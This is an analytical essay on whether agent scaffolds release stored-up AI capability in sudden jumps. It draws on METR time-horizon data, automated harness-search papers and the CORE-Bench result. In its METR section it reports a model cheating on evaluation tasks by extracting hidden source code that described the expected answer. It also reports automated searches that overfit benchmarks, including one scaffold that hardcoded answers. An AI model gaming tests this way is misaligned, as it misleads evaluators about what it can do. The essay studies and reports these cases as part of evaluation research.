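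Starace's results offer some support for separate checks. In Level 2 runs where a tool failed, the models still reached the right answer 38% of the time with ReAct and 57% with Planner-Actor-Rater. But they reached it 51% of the time with planner-then-executor, which has no rater, so most of the improvement may have come from planning or from the different tools.

A bank that gives its staff a capable model without access to customer files therefore misses out on more with each new model, and would see a larger gain if it added that access later. If the bank lacks only good planning instructions, the next model may provide most of the missing benefit without any new scaffold.

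## Whether scaffolds come late, and how delay changes the jump

A late scaffold can unlock only the unused capability that accumulated before it arrived. If engineers build a good scaffold within weeks of each new model, little accumulates, and delay can't cause much of a jump. In 2023 there was reason to expect delay, because AI companies seemed to be spending far more on models than on agents.

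### Christiano's argument about cheap gains

Paul Christiano, who had worried in his exchange with Habryka that neglecting agents could lead to a sudden advance, explained why in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023). Companies were investing billions of dollars in larger language models. If they invested only millions in agents, and agents mattered a lot for overall performance, small additional investments in agents could improve AI considerably. As the incentives grew, investment would rise quickly and developers would make the easy gains in a short time. Christiano called these neglected gains "dry tinder". The figure of millions was hypothetical, and he did not estimate actual spending on agents.

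If this is right, early work on agents leaves less to do later. Christiano guessed that speeding up AI progress by one day now, through better agents, would slow later progress by half a day. He was sympathetic to estimates from 0 days, where the whole speed-up lasts, to 0.9, where almost all of it eventually disappears.

The giveback depends on how neglected an area is. Speeding up every kind of progress by a day must bring the future forward by exactly a day, so the average giveback across all areas is zero. Christiano thought the giveback was above zero for neglected areas, because they can easily expand later, and below zero for heavily funded ones. He thought it was well below zero for better and more plentiful computing hardware.

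He also thought that time would be worth more later, because as AI systems become dangerous, more people will work on safety and they will be able to study systems closer to the ones they worry about. He guessed that an extra day at that stage would be worth about two days now. At that rate, getting back half a day later makes up for losing a day now. With a giveback of 0.9, a later day would need to be worth only 1.1 times as much, and with a giveback of 0, nothing could make up for the loss. For government policy, he expected the value of a day to double several more times. Even so, Christiano was ambivalent about faster progress on agents and discouraged people from pursuing it as a way to improve safety.

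One objection is that successful agents attract money and researchers, so speeding up progress on agents now might also speed it up later. Christiano thought the previous ten years of AI were evidence against this, though he admitted the question wasn't straightforward. Coding agents now earn their makers a lot of money, some of which presumably pays for new models. That would make the giveback smaller than he guessed.

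### The same gains, early and late

Suppose new models add 10 points a year to a test score that starts at zero, and better scaffolds could add 20 points in all. If engineers spread the scaffold work over four years, the score rises by 15 points a year to 60. If they release it all at the end of the four years, the score rises by 10 points a year to 40 and then jumps by 20, as much as it gained in the previous two years.

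The table adds two other schedules. The score reaches 60 after four years in every case.

| When the scaffold gains arrive | Largest rise in three months | Largest rise in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Steadily over four years | 3.75 | 15 |
| Steadily over the fourth year | 7.5 | 30 |
| All at once, at the end | 22.5 | 30 |
| All at once, at the start | 22.5 | 30 |

Lateness alone doesn't make progress sudden, because a scaffold that adds 20 points causes an equally large jump whether it arrives on the first day or in the fourth year. Delay matters because gains that engineers would have found one at a time can accumulate and arrive together. But accumulated gains can also arrive gradually. If engineers neglect scaffolds for three years and then spend a year catching up, the largest three-month rise is a third as big as it would be if all the gains came in a single release.

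This example assumes a giveback of 1, meaning that the late history catches up completely. With Christiano's guess of 0.5, the late burst of work would recover only half of the 20-point lead, so the jump would be 10 points. With 0.9 it would be 18 points, and with 0 there would be no jump. Christiano allowed that some of the work takes time no matter how much money is available. For instance, engineers may have to watch people use an agent for months before they know what to fix.

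During the delay, newer models can also absorb some of what scaffolds used to do, which reduces the store. Suppose the store grows by 5 points a year, and each year training moves 30% of what was already in it into the models. It then holds 12.7 points after four years and 15.7 after eight, compared with 20 and 40 without absorption. Users still get the absorbed points, but a few at a time, through new models. Under these assumptions, a very long delay makes the jump only slightly larger than a moderate delay would.

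### Aschenbrenner's "sonic boom"

*Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024), an essay on the future of AI by a former OpenAI employee, gives a different argument for a jump. Aschenbrenner used "unhobbling" for improvements that let a model apply abilities it already has, including scaffolds, tools and some kinds of training. He expected these to turn chatbots into a "drop-in remote worker", an agent that joins a company, reads its documents, uses a computer as an employee would and works alone for weeks.

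Before that, companies would have less capable systems, and to profit from them they would have to change their procedures and build new software, which takes a long time. The remote worker would be much easier to adopt. Aschenbrenner thought it plausible that adapting to the intermediate systems would take longer than building the remote worker. The economic value companies get from AI could then rise from a little to a lot somewhat discontinuously, which he called a "sonic boom".

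Suppose the share of a company's office work that AI could do rises by 20 percentage points a year, to 80% after four years. The company adapts slowly, so by then AI does only 20% of the work. If the company hardly has to adapt to use the next agent, the share AI actually does could go from 20% to 80% within months, even though the share it could do rose steadily.

Aschenbrenner's claim is about economic value, and it doesn't require late scaffolds. Christiano's jump happens because developers neglect agents, whereas Aschenbrenner thought developers were rapidly taking the easy gains and their customers would be slow to adapt. Heavy spending on agents should therefore shrink Christiano's jump, but it could enlarge Aschenbrenner's by making the AI remote worker arrive sooner, while companies are still adapting to earlier AI systems.

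The weak point is the assumption that the remote worker would be easy to adopt. A company would still have to decide which files the worker may open, what it may do without asking, and who answers for its mistakes. Companies that had made these decisions for weaker agents would find the new one easier to adopt, but they would also have gained more of the value already, so their jump would be smaller.

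### Scaffolds that had to wait for better models

A lack of money or interest was not the main obstacle for some early agents. Christiano noted in 2023 that Auto-GPT and LangChain, a toolkit for building software around models, seemed to have caught on before they worked in practice, and that people had independently developed such tools several times. Similarly, within two months of GPT-3's release, several people separately discovered that a model can do better if it reasons in writing before it answers. Christiano thought this technique didn't spread at first because few people had access to GPT-3 and the technique didn't yet work very well.

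In the 50-step task, a scaffold can be available and still be of little use. Suppose a weak model makes an error in 10% of steps and fixes only a fifth of its errors when a scaffold points them out. The scaffold raises its success rate from 0.5% to 1.5%. A later model makes an error in 2% of steps and fixes 80% of its errors with the same scaffold, which raises its success rate from 36% to 82%. Building the scaffold years earlier would have changed almost nothing, and the sudden improvement would still have come with the better model.

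Running a new scaffold with an old model helps tell the two cases apart. If the old model does much better with it, the scaffold was late. If it doesn't, the scaffold probably needed a better model.

By this test, scaffolds were somewhat late in 2023 and 2024. Aschenbrenner cites agent-task results from METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. GPT-4 completed about 20% of the tasks when OpenAI first released it and nearly 40% by mid-2024, with the same base model. Some of that gain came from further training rather than scaffolds. The heavy elicitation effort that nearly doubled Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on SWE-bench also suggests that scaffolds were late.

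By 2026, however, Claude Opus 5 did about as well at programming in a year-old release of Claude Code as in the current one. The older scaffold was already good enough for a model that didn't exist when engineers wrote it. This suggests that scaffolds don't trail far behind models, at least for fixing bugs.

### The 2025 debate about an overhang

In 2025, contributors to the online forum LessWrong argued about whether AI was in an overhang. Those who thought so pointed out that companies were putting most of their money and research into larger models, and that an hour of learning to write better prompts still brought large gains. One of them argued that safety testers would underestimate a model unless they were better at drawing out its abilities than engineers would be over the next two, five or ten years, but conceded that the easiest gains are made first, which shrinks the overhang.

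A skeptic replied that coding products owed less to their scaffolds than people assumed. Claude Opus 4 solved 67% of the problems on SWE-bench with only a command line, compared with 74% in a better set-up. METR had put a lot of effort into scaffolds for its own tests, and by its own measurements had beaten many commercial ones. Yet this work gained METR less than waiting six months for better-trained models would have. The skeptic took this as some evidence that even the best scaffold of the next three years wouldn't have changed METR's results drastically.

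If that comparison is right, METR could have released all its scaffold work in one day and still caused a jump of less than half a year of progress. The extrapolation to three years is much less certain, because METR is small and its tasks resembled SWE-bench, where a simple scaffold already does well. A company with hundreds of engineers might find improvements that METR missed.

Much of the rest of the debate was about work unlike programming. In the AI Village, a public experiment, agents pursue open-ended goals using ordinary computers. In Vending-Bench, an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business. One contributor thought many of the agents' blunders in both projects came from poor scaffolding, and guessed that people had spent at least ten times as many hours on Claude Code as on either project's scaffold. Anthropic also blamed a lack of scaffolding, such as easier-to-use business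 tools, for many of the mistakes a Claude model made when running a small shop.

Others answered that models are worse at using a graphical interface than at writing code, so more blunders don't prove the scaffold is at fault. The skeptic didn't find it obvious that the best scaffold of the next three years would help the AI Village more than a model six months newer. Nobody in the exchange had run that comparison, though it would be fairly easy to run in hindsight.

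The skeptic was more worried about an overhang in training. Models that reason at length before answering had improved quickly with additional training, which suggested that earlier models had untapped abilities. Aschenbrenner had anticipated something like this in 2024. He thought GPT-4 could make good use of only a few hundred tokens of reasoning, or a few minutes of human thought, and that a small amount of reinforcement learning might extend this to the equivalent of months. Extrapolating from a board game, he guessed that 10,000 times as much reasoning could help as much as 1,000 times the training compute, roughly the difference between GPT-3 and GPT-4. So a large overhang can exist even when scaffolds are up to date, and a new scaffold won't necessarily bring out the untapped abilities.

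### More money for agents

The contrast between billions and millions no longer describes the industry well. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* counts hundreds of AI startups that have each raised at least $100 million, though it includes AI companies of every kind, so the count doesn't show how much went into scaffolds. But Anthropic and OpenAI now sell coding agents as major products and have strong reasons to take any cheap gain they can find.

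Competition on benchmarks suggests the same. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) lists nine hand-built scaffolds that different teams had tested with Claude Opus 4.6 on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of 89 command-line tasks. The best scored 81.8%, but Lee and colleagues couldn't reproduce that score from the scaffold's public code. The next two scored 75.3% and 74.7%. With this many teams working on the same 89 tasks, few of the remaining improvements are likely to be both easy and large.

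Some researchers still think scaffolds are falling behind. Zhang and colleagues argue that scaffolds get too little attention relative to their effect on long tasks. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) write in *Agentic Harness Engineering* that engineers adapt scaffolds by hand and struggle to keep up with new models, so the gap between scaffolds and models is widening. Neither paper measures that gap over time. The Claude Code result suggests that it isn't widening for bug fixing. It may well be wider in fields where fewer people sell agents.

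### Scaffolds designed by AI

Coding agents can also help close the gap. In Lee and colleagues' system, Meta-Harness, a coding agent writes new scaffolds. The agent can read a folder containing the code, scores and complete logs of every earlier attempt. It works out why those attempts failed and proposes a new version, which the software tests and adds to the folder. A typical run tries about 60 scaffolds and takes a few hours. Lee and colleagues think the method became practical only around early 2026, after coding agents had improved a lot, so it is another scaffold technique that depended on better models.

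The gains over good existing designs were mostly modest. On Terminal-Bench 2, the new scaffold scored 76.4% with Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 74.7% for one of the scaffolds the search started from. This is a difference of one or two tasks, and the search had used the same tasks. On olympiad mathematics, a scaffold that looks up similar solved problems scored 4.7 points higher on average than no lookup, but only 1.3 points higher than a standard keyword search. The largest gain was on a task with fewer competing scaffolds, sorting legal, medical and chemical texts into categories, where accuracy rose from 40.9% with the best earlier scaffold to 48.6%.

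Lin and colleagues' system, AHE, starts from a scaffold with a single command-line tool. An agent edits the scaffold and records which tasks each change should fix and which it might break. The next round of tests checks these predictions, and the software reverses changes that didn't work. This search took ten rounds and about 32 hours, and it raised GPT-5.4's score on Terminal-Bench 2 to 77.0%, compared with 71.9% in Codex.

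Lin and colleagues added the new memory, tools and middleware to the original scaffold, each on its own. The three gains added up to 11.1 points, more than the 7.3 points from the complete scaffold. The parts partly duplicated one another, for example by making the agent check its work repeatedly. This overlap makes a sudden release of capability less likely than if every part were nearly useless until the last one arrived.

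The finished scaffold also raised the scores of three models from other companies by 5 to 10 points on the same tasks. But on SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.4's score rose only from 75.2% to 75.6%, or two more problems solved out of 500, while the model used 12% fewer tokens.

### How much of the gain is real

An automated search tries many scaffolds and keeps the one that scores best, but that score can reflect luck or overfitting to the test. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared a version of AHE with giving the model five attempts at each task. The comparison used three models on a corrected version of Terminal-Bench 2, with and without access to the tests that determine whether an answer is right. The table shows the average percentage of tasks solved.

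| Method | Without the tests | With the tests |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt in the original scaffold | 68.2 | 67.6 |
| Five attempts, then choose one | 72.3 | 82.0 |
| Five rounds of scaffold redesign | 67.4 | 69.7 |

The 82% is inflated because the software could use the official tests to pick out a correct answer, which users usually can't do. The 72.3% is a fairer comparison because the model had to choose the answer itself, and that score was still higher than redesign's. Wang and colleagues also ran the search on 45 tasks and tried the result on 34 others. The average score was 63.2% both before and after the search.

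They ran AHE in a more limited form than its inventors did, with five rounds instead of ten, one attempt per task in each round, and the component that collects ideas from existing agents turned off. A longer search might have done better. Still, a flat result on new tasks is some evidence against the idea that an automated search could find a large store of general improvements.

Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, tried to divide such gains into parts:

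*total gain = overfitting + extra computation + remainder*

To measure overfitting, they disabled any shortcuts they found in the new scaffold and recorded how far its score fell. To measure the effect of extra computation, they gave the old scaffold as much computation as the new one used. They examined 25 combinations of model, benchmark and search method, and 21 showed a clear gain. On average, overfitting explained 54% of the gain and extra computation 14%, so at most 32% could be general improvement.

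The most extreme case was on ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. The search expanded a small model's scaffold from 66 lines of code to 503, and the score rose to 100%. But the new scaffold never called the model, so it drew out none of the model's latent capability. It used a built-in list of where objects tend to be and fixed instructions for each type of chore.

The 54% doesn't apply to every kind of work. Thirteen of the 21 combinations used ALFWorld or a mathematics test with easy shortcuts. In the five that used SWE-bench, about 90% of the gain on average remained after excluding detected overfitting and the effect of extra computation. But those five used fairly small models, and in two of them the new scaffold did worse than the old one on problems not used in the search. With the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8, AHE produced no improvement on SWE-bench. Ding and colleagues'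 results fit the view that almost no easy gains remain in programming for the best models.

Some gains carry over to similar work. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) describes a four-round search for better scaffolds that started from Claude Code and used three tasks in optimizing computer systems. The average score rose by 0.12 on those three tasks, by 0.06 on other tasks of the same kind and by 0.03 with a different model. There was no clear gain on unrelated kinds of tasks. *Forging More Tasks into Better Harnesses* (2026) reports that searching over larger sets of tasks doesn't consistently produce better scaffolds.

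### Large gains in unfamiliar games

Automated redesign did much better in games. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of visual games whose rules and goal the player has to discover. Wang and colleagues started from a strong scaffold and let the agent rewrite it while playing, and the agent added tools such as one that compares two successive screens. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 43.3 over 25 games with a fixed scaffold and 77.5 when it could rewrite the scaffold, using the same number of actions. GPT-5.6 Terra's average rose from 21.1 to 38.2, and its score in one game rose from 11.8 to 100.

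These games favor a better scaffold more than Terminal-Bench does because they are unfamiliar, left the models a lot of room to improve, and give constant feedback. Wang and colleagues suggest that a command line and a basic prompt are already enough for most command-line tasks that a model can solve at all. The gains still available from better scaffolding can therefore be close to zero in one field and large in another, even for the same model.

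But the agent designed a separate scaffold for each game, so nobody could release the result as one product that improves all games at once. Here too, waiting for the next model seems to have raised scores more than redesigning the scaffold. With Opus 4.8, the original scaffold scored 59.3, or 77.5 after the agent had also rewritten its tools and instructions. With Claude Opus 5, its inventors report perfect scores on all 25 games. The budgets may have differed, so this comparison isn't exact.

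### Faster design, smaller steps

Automated design could make progress smoother or more sudden. Suppose again that neglected scaffold improvements build up at 5 points a year. Engineers who overhaul a scaffold every two years gain 10 points at a time, while a company that runs an automated search after each new model, twice a year, gains 2.5 points each time. But if a company neglects its scaffold for four years and then runs its first search, it could gain 20 points in a few days. The largest jump would come when automated design first reaches a neglected field.

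Developers can also remove the delay by improving the scaffold and the model together. *WHALE* (2026) describes a method that combines Meta-Harness's search with model training. If companies do this before they release a model, the scaffold gain arrives with the model, so no store of unused gains builds up, but the release becomes a larger step.

A neglected field may still be hard to search, however, because an automated search needs some way to score its attempts. When Wang and colleagues withheld the tests, redesign lowered GPT-5.4's score from 75.3% to 69.7%, because the model had to judge its own work and often did so badly. Developers have probably worked much less on scaffolds for running a shop or negotiating a contract than on those for programming, but a company that changes a shop or contract scaffold may wait months to find out whether the change helped.

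## Whether measured AI progress shows jumps caused by scaffolds

If new scaffolds sometimes released years of stored-up capability at once, records of AI progress should show sharp rises that began with a scaffold rather than a model. Sharp rises are uncommon in technology generally. AI Impacts examined 37 technological trends and found ten events that each clearly equaled more than a century of earlier progress, and another five that each equaled between ten and a hundred years (Grace 2020).

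Even this probably overstates how common such events are, because AI Impacts (2015) picked trends that seemed likely to contain large discontinuities. It treats the result as a loose upper bound. A LessWrong post, *A prior for technological discontinuities*, found a rate of 32% in a different list of technologies. AI Impacts replied that it had investigated eight items on that list and found discontinuities in three. But some items, such as robotics, cover many separate technologies, so the rate for a single technology should be much lower.

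These findings are a good reason to doubt any forecast that a scaffold will bring decades of progress overnight. They provide little evidence about smaller jumps, such as the largest cost savings from scaffolds, which equal two to four years of progress.

AI Impacts also gives a reason to expect gradual progress from software. A new audio player can run on many computers, but most already have a slightly worse one, so the gain on each is small. Similarly, programmers who already use a decent scaffold gain little from a new one.

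### How METR measures time horizons

The best-known long record of what AI agents can do is METR's series of time horizons, a measure that Kwa and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR first pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs a model six times on each task, inside a scaffold, and fits a curve to the results. The curve can be written as:

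*odds of success = (h ÷ t)^β*

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon, and *β* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If *β* is 1, an agent with a two-hour horizon has a 67% chance of succeeding on a one-hour task (odds of two to one) and a 33% chance on a four-hour task.

The curve describes an average over very different tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. Of the tasks lasting 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

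In METR's original series, the longest horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded the test from 170 to 228 tasks and estimated a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) updated the measurements in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are still doubling every 3.6 months.

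Progress this fast makes AI Impacts' ten-year threshold useless for time horizons. Ten years of doubling every 131 days would multiply the horizon by about 250 million. The scaffold in the 50-step example raises the horizon fivefold, which equals about ten months of progress at that rate. Users would certainly notice that jump, but it would fall far short of the threshold.

### The speed-up since 2024

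The series does show a change of pace, which coincides with the arrival of reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted different curves to four measures of progress, including METR's time horizons, and found that three had sped up. Separate trends for ordinary models and reasoning models fit best. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as ordinary models.

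Epoch AI dates this change to 2024 and notes that developers were also using more reinforcement learning and more computation per answer at about that time. This looks like the training overhang that worried the LessWrong skeptic more than scaffolds did. Scaffolds may also have contributed, because the fourth measure, which showed no speed-up, gives models no outside tools and only five attempts to submit working code. However, Epoch AI suspects that developers hadn't trained models for such conditions, and it had only about a year of earlier data to compare.

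Part of the speed-up in METR's series may come from how METR measures difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon with much less improvement than it needs to go from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR estimates a horizon of under four minutes for GPT-4 and an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025. The leading models crossed the easy stretch between those horizons during the period in which Epoch AI found the speed-up. But two measures that don't use human working times also sped up, so METR's measure of difficulty can't be the whole explanation.

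The clearest candidate for a jump since then also coincided with a model release. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, two months after Claude Opus 4.6. *Over eight months of progress in two* used the new model's score on a general capability index to estimate that the time horizon had risen from about 12 hours to 87. At the post's doubling time of three months, that rise would have taken about eight and a half months, so the model arrived roughly six and a half months ahead of trend. One commenter in the discussion *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* attributed the jump to a step change in model size and training compute.

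METR couldn't confirm the size of that jump because its tasks at the time gave unreliable results above 16 hours. Its estimates had already become imprecise with Opus 4.6. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives that model's time horizon as about 12 hours, compared with five hours for Opus 4.5 ten weeks earlier, but the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours.

The overall trend is much more certain than any one model's time horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data to account for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. So the data can establish a lasting change in the pace of progress fairly well, but a one-time gain equal to a few months of progress could easily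 go unnoticed.

Scaffolds might also speed up progress indirectly, by helping AI agents develop the next models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarizes METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 (uncertainty range 1.3 to 3 times). METR thinks AI's research work probably caused most of the increase. Those agents work inside scaffolds, so better scaffolds may have contributed. Readers can't tell how much from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

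### The claim of a step change in late 2025

Some users think METR's series missed a jump caused by a scaffold. The LessWrong post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, from April 2026, argues that AI could do dramatically more for software engineers in December 2025 than in April 2025, and that much of the difference came from Claude Code and Codex. It notes that many people called the November release of Claude Opus 4.5 alongside a major Claude Code update a "step-change" moment. According to the post, METR never tested models in these products and so had underestimated the best available AI since May 2025.

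METR's figures show nothing unusual in that period. The horizon rose 2.6-fold, from 121 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in April 2025 to 320 minutes for Opus 4.5 in November. That is slightly less than the threefold rise expected from a doubling time of 131 days. But if the critics were right about the scaffolds, METR's method couldn't have detected the jump.

But METR had tested both products, and the critics corrected their post when a commenter pointed this out. METR had published a comparison in February 2026 of Opus 4.5 in Claude Code with Opus 4.5 in ReAct, and of GPT-5 in Codex with GPT-5 in Triframe. ReAct and Triframe are METR's standard scaffolds. Before each action in Triframe, one copy of the model gives advice, several others propose actions, and further copies rate the proposals. Triframe then carries out the best one.

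METR checked whether the differences could be luck by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing a new set of results at random from the real ones and recalculating both horizons each time. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of these samples, so neither had a clear advantage. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, which favors Triframe but isn't statistically significant. Earlier trials with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max hadn't shown major improvements either.

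METR checked whether the test had been unfair to the products. It read transcripts of tasks where the products did much worse than METR's own scaffolds, and it corrected cases where the scoring software had rejected right answers over stray spaces or line breaks. It also raised Claude Code's budget from 8 million tokens to 32 million, in case it needed more, but the horizon barely changed.

METR thinks it plausible that GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 specialized for programming, would have used Codex much better than GPT-5 did, but doubts this would more than double the time horizon. A doubling would still equal more than four months of progress. METR also says its connections to the two products were rough, and thinks small changes, such as prompting the agents not to give up early, could help moderately.

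### Work with a person present

The most serious limitation is that METR's agents work alone, whereas people mostly use Claude Code and Codex interactively, checking the work as it goes along. At the end of many runs, GPT-5 in Codex wrote a short report and offered to do more if the user wanted, although there was no user. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code made a four-step plan, concluded at the fourth step that its solution wasn't very good, and submitted it anyway. A programmer watching might have told it to try another approach.

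An update that made an agent easier to watch and correct could therefore help programmers a great deal without affecting METR's results. The people who noticed a step change in November 2025 may well have been right about their own work. But the new model and the new version of Claude Code arrived together, so no one can tell from their experience which one caused the change.

METR's tasks also have clear instructions and success criteria that a computer can check, while much of a programmer's real work has neither. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons from OpenAI's and Google's internal work with estimates based on METR's series. At an 80% success rate, the estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The estimates are extrapolated from a capability index, not measured by METR, so the conversion may account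 for some of the gap.

The November 2026 update added tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Nobody has published a comparison of scaffolds on these tasks, so a good scaffold might help more with them than with programming.

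Scaffolds can also affect the measured horizon through cheating. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than with any other public model it had run in ReAct. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts. METR also believes that a scaffold's prompt wording can influence how often models cheat, so changing the scaffold could shift the measured horizon without changing the agent's capability.

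### CORE-Bench, from 42% to solved

One model's score on CORE-Bench, a benchmark for scientific work, jumped after a change of scaffold. CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce particular results from a published paper using the paper's code and data. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard team reported a score of 42% for Claude Opus 4.5 in CORE-Agent, its standard scaffold for the benchmark. The researcher Nicholas Carlini then told the team that the same model did far better in Claude Code.

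The team spent three days checking Carlini's results. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports that Opus 4.5 scored 78% in Claude Code. Carlini had also found grading errors. Some answers had lost credit over tiny rounding differences, and the software had marked others wrong even though they followed a valid reading of the question. The team accepted eight answers after checking them by hand and dropped one task that nobody could complete any more because a dataset had disappeared from the web. This raised the score to 95%, and the team declared the benchmark solved in early December 2025, a week after publishing the 42% score.

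The scaffold accounts for 36 of the 53 points, about two-thirds, and corrected grading for the other 17. This split is approximate because grading errors may also have lowered Opus 4.5's score in CORE-Agent, and the team didn't report a corrected one. The team thinks many of the grading errors didn't appear until agents were good enough to find correct solutions that the benchmark's designers hadn't expected.

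Claude Code didn't help every model. The table shows scores before the grading corrections.

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | about 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |

Before the switch, the best score with the CORE-Agent scaffold was 51%, from Opus 4.1. Changing only the model, to Opus 4.5, lowered the score by 9 points, and changing only the scaffold, to Claude Code, lowered it by about 9. Changing both raised it by 27 points. The hypothetical factory's switch to flexible machines and short production runs followed the same pattern.

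With only forty-odd tasks, luck could explain much of the two losses but could hardly explain the 36-point gain. The team suggests two explanations. Anthropic may have tuned its 4.5 models to work well in Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models but hindered a stronger one.

The best accuracy on the benchmark was around 20% when the team built it and had since climbed by about 31 points. The new combination added another 27 points, nearly matching all the earlier progress. But Claude Code had already been on the market for months when Opus 4.5 came out, so anyone who used the two together had the better performance from the first day. Only the leaderboard's test of the combination came late, by about a week.

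### Why a broad series stays smoother

Claude Code raised Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench from 42% to 78%, which multiplies the odds of success by 4.9. If it had helped as much on METR's tasks, then with *β* equal to 1, Opus 4.5's time horizon would have risen by the same factor, from a little over five hours to about 26. METR would probably have detected an improvement that large, but its comparison found no sign of one.

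METR tests many kinds of task, so a fault in one kind has little effect on the overall result. Suppose a new scaffold raises success from 42% to 78% on a tenth of the tasks near the agent's horizon and does nothing for the others. Average success on tasks near the horizon would rise by 3.6 points. If that average started at 50%, the horizon would grow by about 16%, which is less than a month of progress, so the rise that made news on one benchmark would not be visible in METR's series.

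METR also starts from a better baseline than the leaderboard team, which used one scaffold for many models because it assumed that models and scaffolds were largely interchangeable. METR first tries new models on a small set of practice tasks and chooses a scaffold that suits them, with Claude Code and Codex now among the options. It also fixes faults that cause avoidable failures. This keeps many such failures out of the results, including some that ordinary users would run into.

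A less reassuring reason for the smoothness is that METR normally adds a point when it measures a new model, not when somebody releases a new scaffold. If a scaffold improved all existing models in March and METR next tested a new model in May, the scaffold's gain would look like part of the new model's progress. Even with accurate measurements, a chart of model releases can't separate the two.

### Rerunning old models in new scaffolds

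Researchers could separate them by testing old and new models in both old and new scaffolds. For one model and one scaffold of each age, the total change has three parts:

*total change = effect of the new model alone + effect of the new scaffold alone + extra effect of combining them*

On CORE-Bench, replacing Opus 4.1 with a newer model while keeping the CORE-Agent scaffold lowers the score by 9 points, and so does replacing only the scaffold. Replacing both raises the score by 27 points, which is 45 more than the sum of the two separate effects. Nearly all evidence of this kind is still partial. Liu and Han, for example, tested a year-old release of Claude Code with a new model but not with an old one.

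Researchers can approximate how scores would have risen if the newest scaffold had always existed by rerunning every older model in it. The table shows invented scores for four models released three months apart, with a new scaffold released at the same time as the fourth.

| Model | Score at release | Rerun in the new scaffold, case A | Rerun in the new scaffold, case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30 | 50 | 31 |
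| Second | 35 | 55 | 36 |
| Third | 40 | 60 | 41 |
| Fourth | 65 | 65 | 65 |

The scores at release jump by 25 points at the end. In case A, the new scaffold would have added 20 points to the old models' scores. If it had existed from the start, the largest rise would have been 5 points, so its late arrival caused the jump. In case B, the scaffold does almost nothing for older models, so the jump would still have been 24 points if the scaffold had arrived earlier. Running the fourth model in the old scaffold would then show whether the model improved by itself or also needed the new scaffold.

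The two sets of runs need the same tasks, grading and spending limits, and enough repeats to tell a real difference from luck. METR made this kind of comparison on five models when it moved its tests from its own software, Vivaria, to a system called Inspect. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria, and METR concluded that those two were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold. But the differences were modest. For example, o3's time horizon was 94 minutes in Vivaria and 78 in Inspect.

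Old models can be hard to rerun. METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models in its series in January 2026, partly because companies had withdrawn some of them and the oldest would have needed major changes to the scaffold. An old model may also do badly in a new scaffold only because nobody adapted the scaffold to it, which would make case A look like case B. Researchers could reduce this problem by giving engineers, or an automated search, the same amount of time to adapt the scaffold to each model.

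A test of the claim about November 2025 would also have to include people. Researchers could randomly assign programmers to do similar jobs with either Opus 4.1 or Opus 4.5, using Claude Code from either before or after the update. If the update was responsible, programmers with the older model should benefit from it too, unless it only works well with Opus 4.5.

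## How quickly new scaffolds reach users

A programmer who already works with an agent can get a better version of it overnight. Switching takes longer for a hospital clerk who has only used a chat window, because the hospital has to install an agent, let it open patient records and decide who checks its work, and the clerk has to learn which tasks to hand over. Deployed capability, meaning what people actually get AI systems to do, rises only as people and their employers complete these steps.

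The times in this table are rough judgments, and they vary a lot with the job.

| Step | One person | A company |
|---|---|---|
| Installing the scaffold | Minutes to hours | Hours to days |
| Granting access to data and tools | Minutes | Weeks to months |
| Learning what to delegate | Months | Months for each worker |
| Changing who checks the work | Weeks to months | Months to years |
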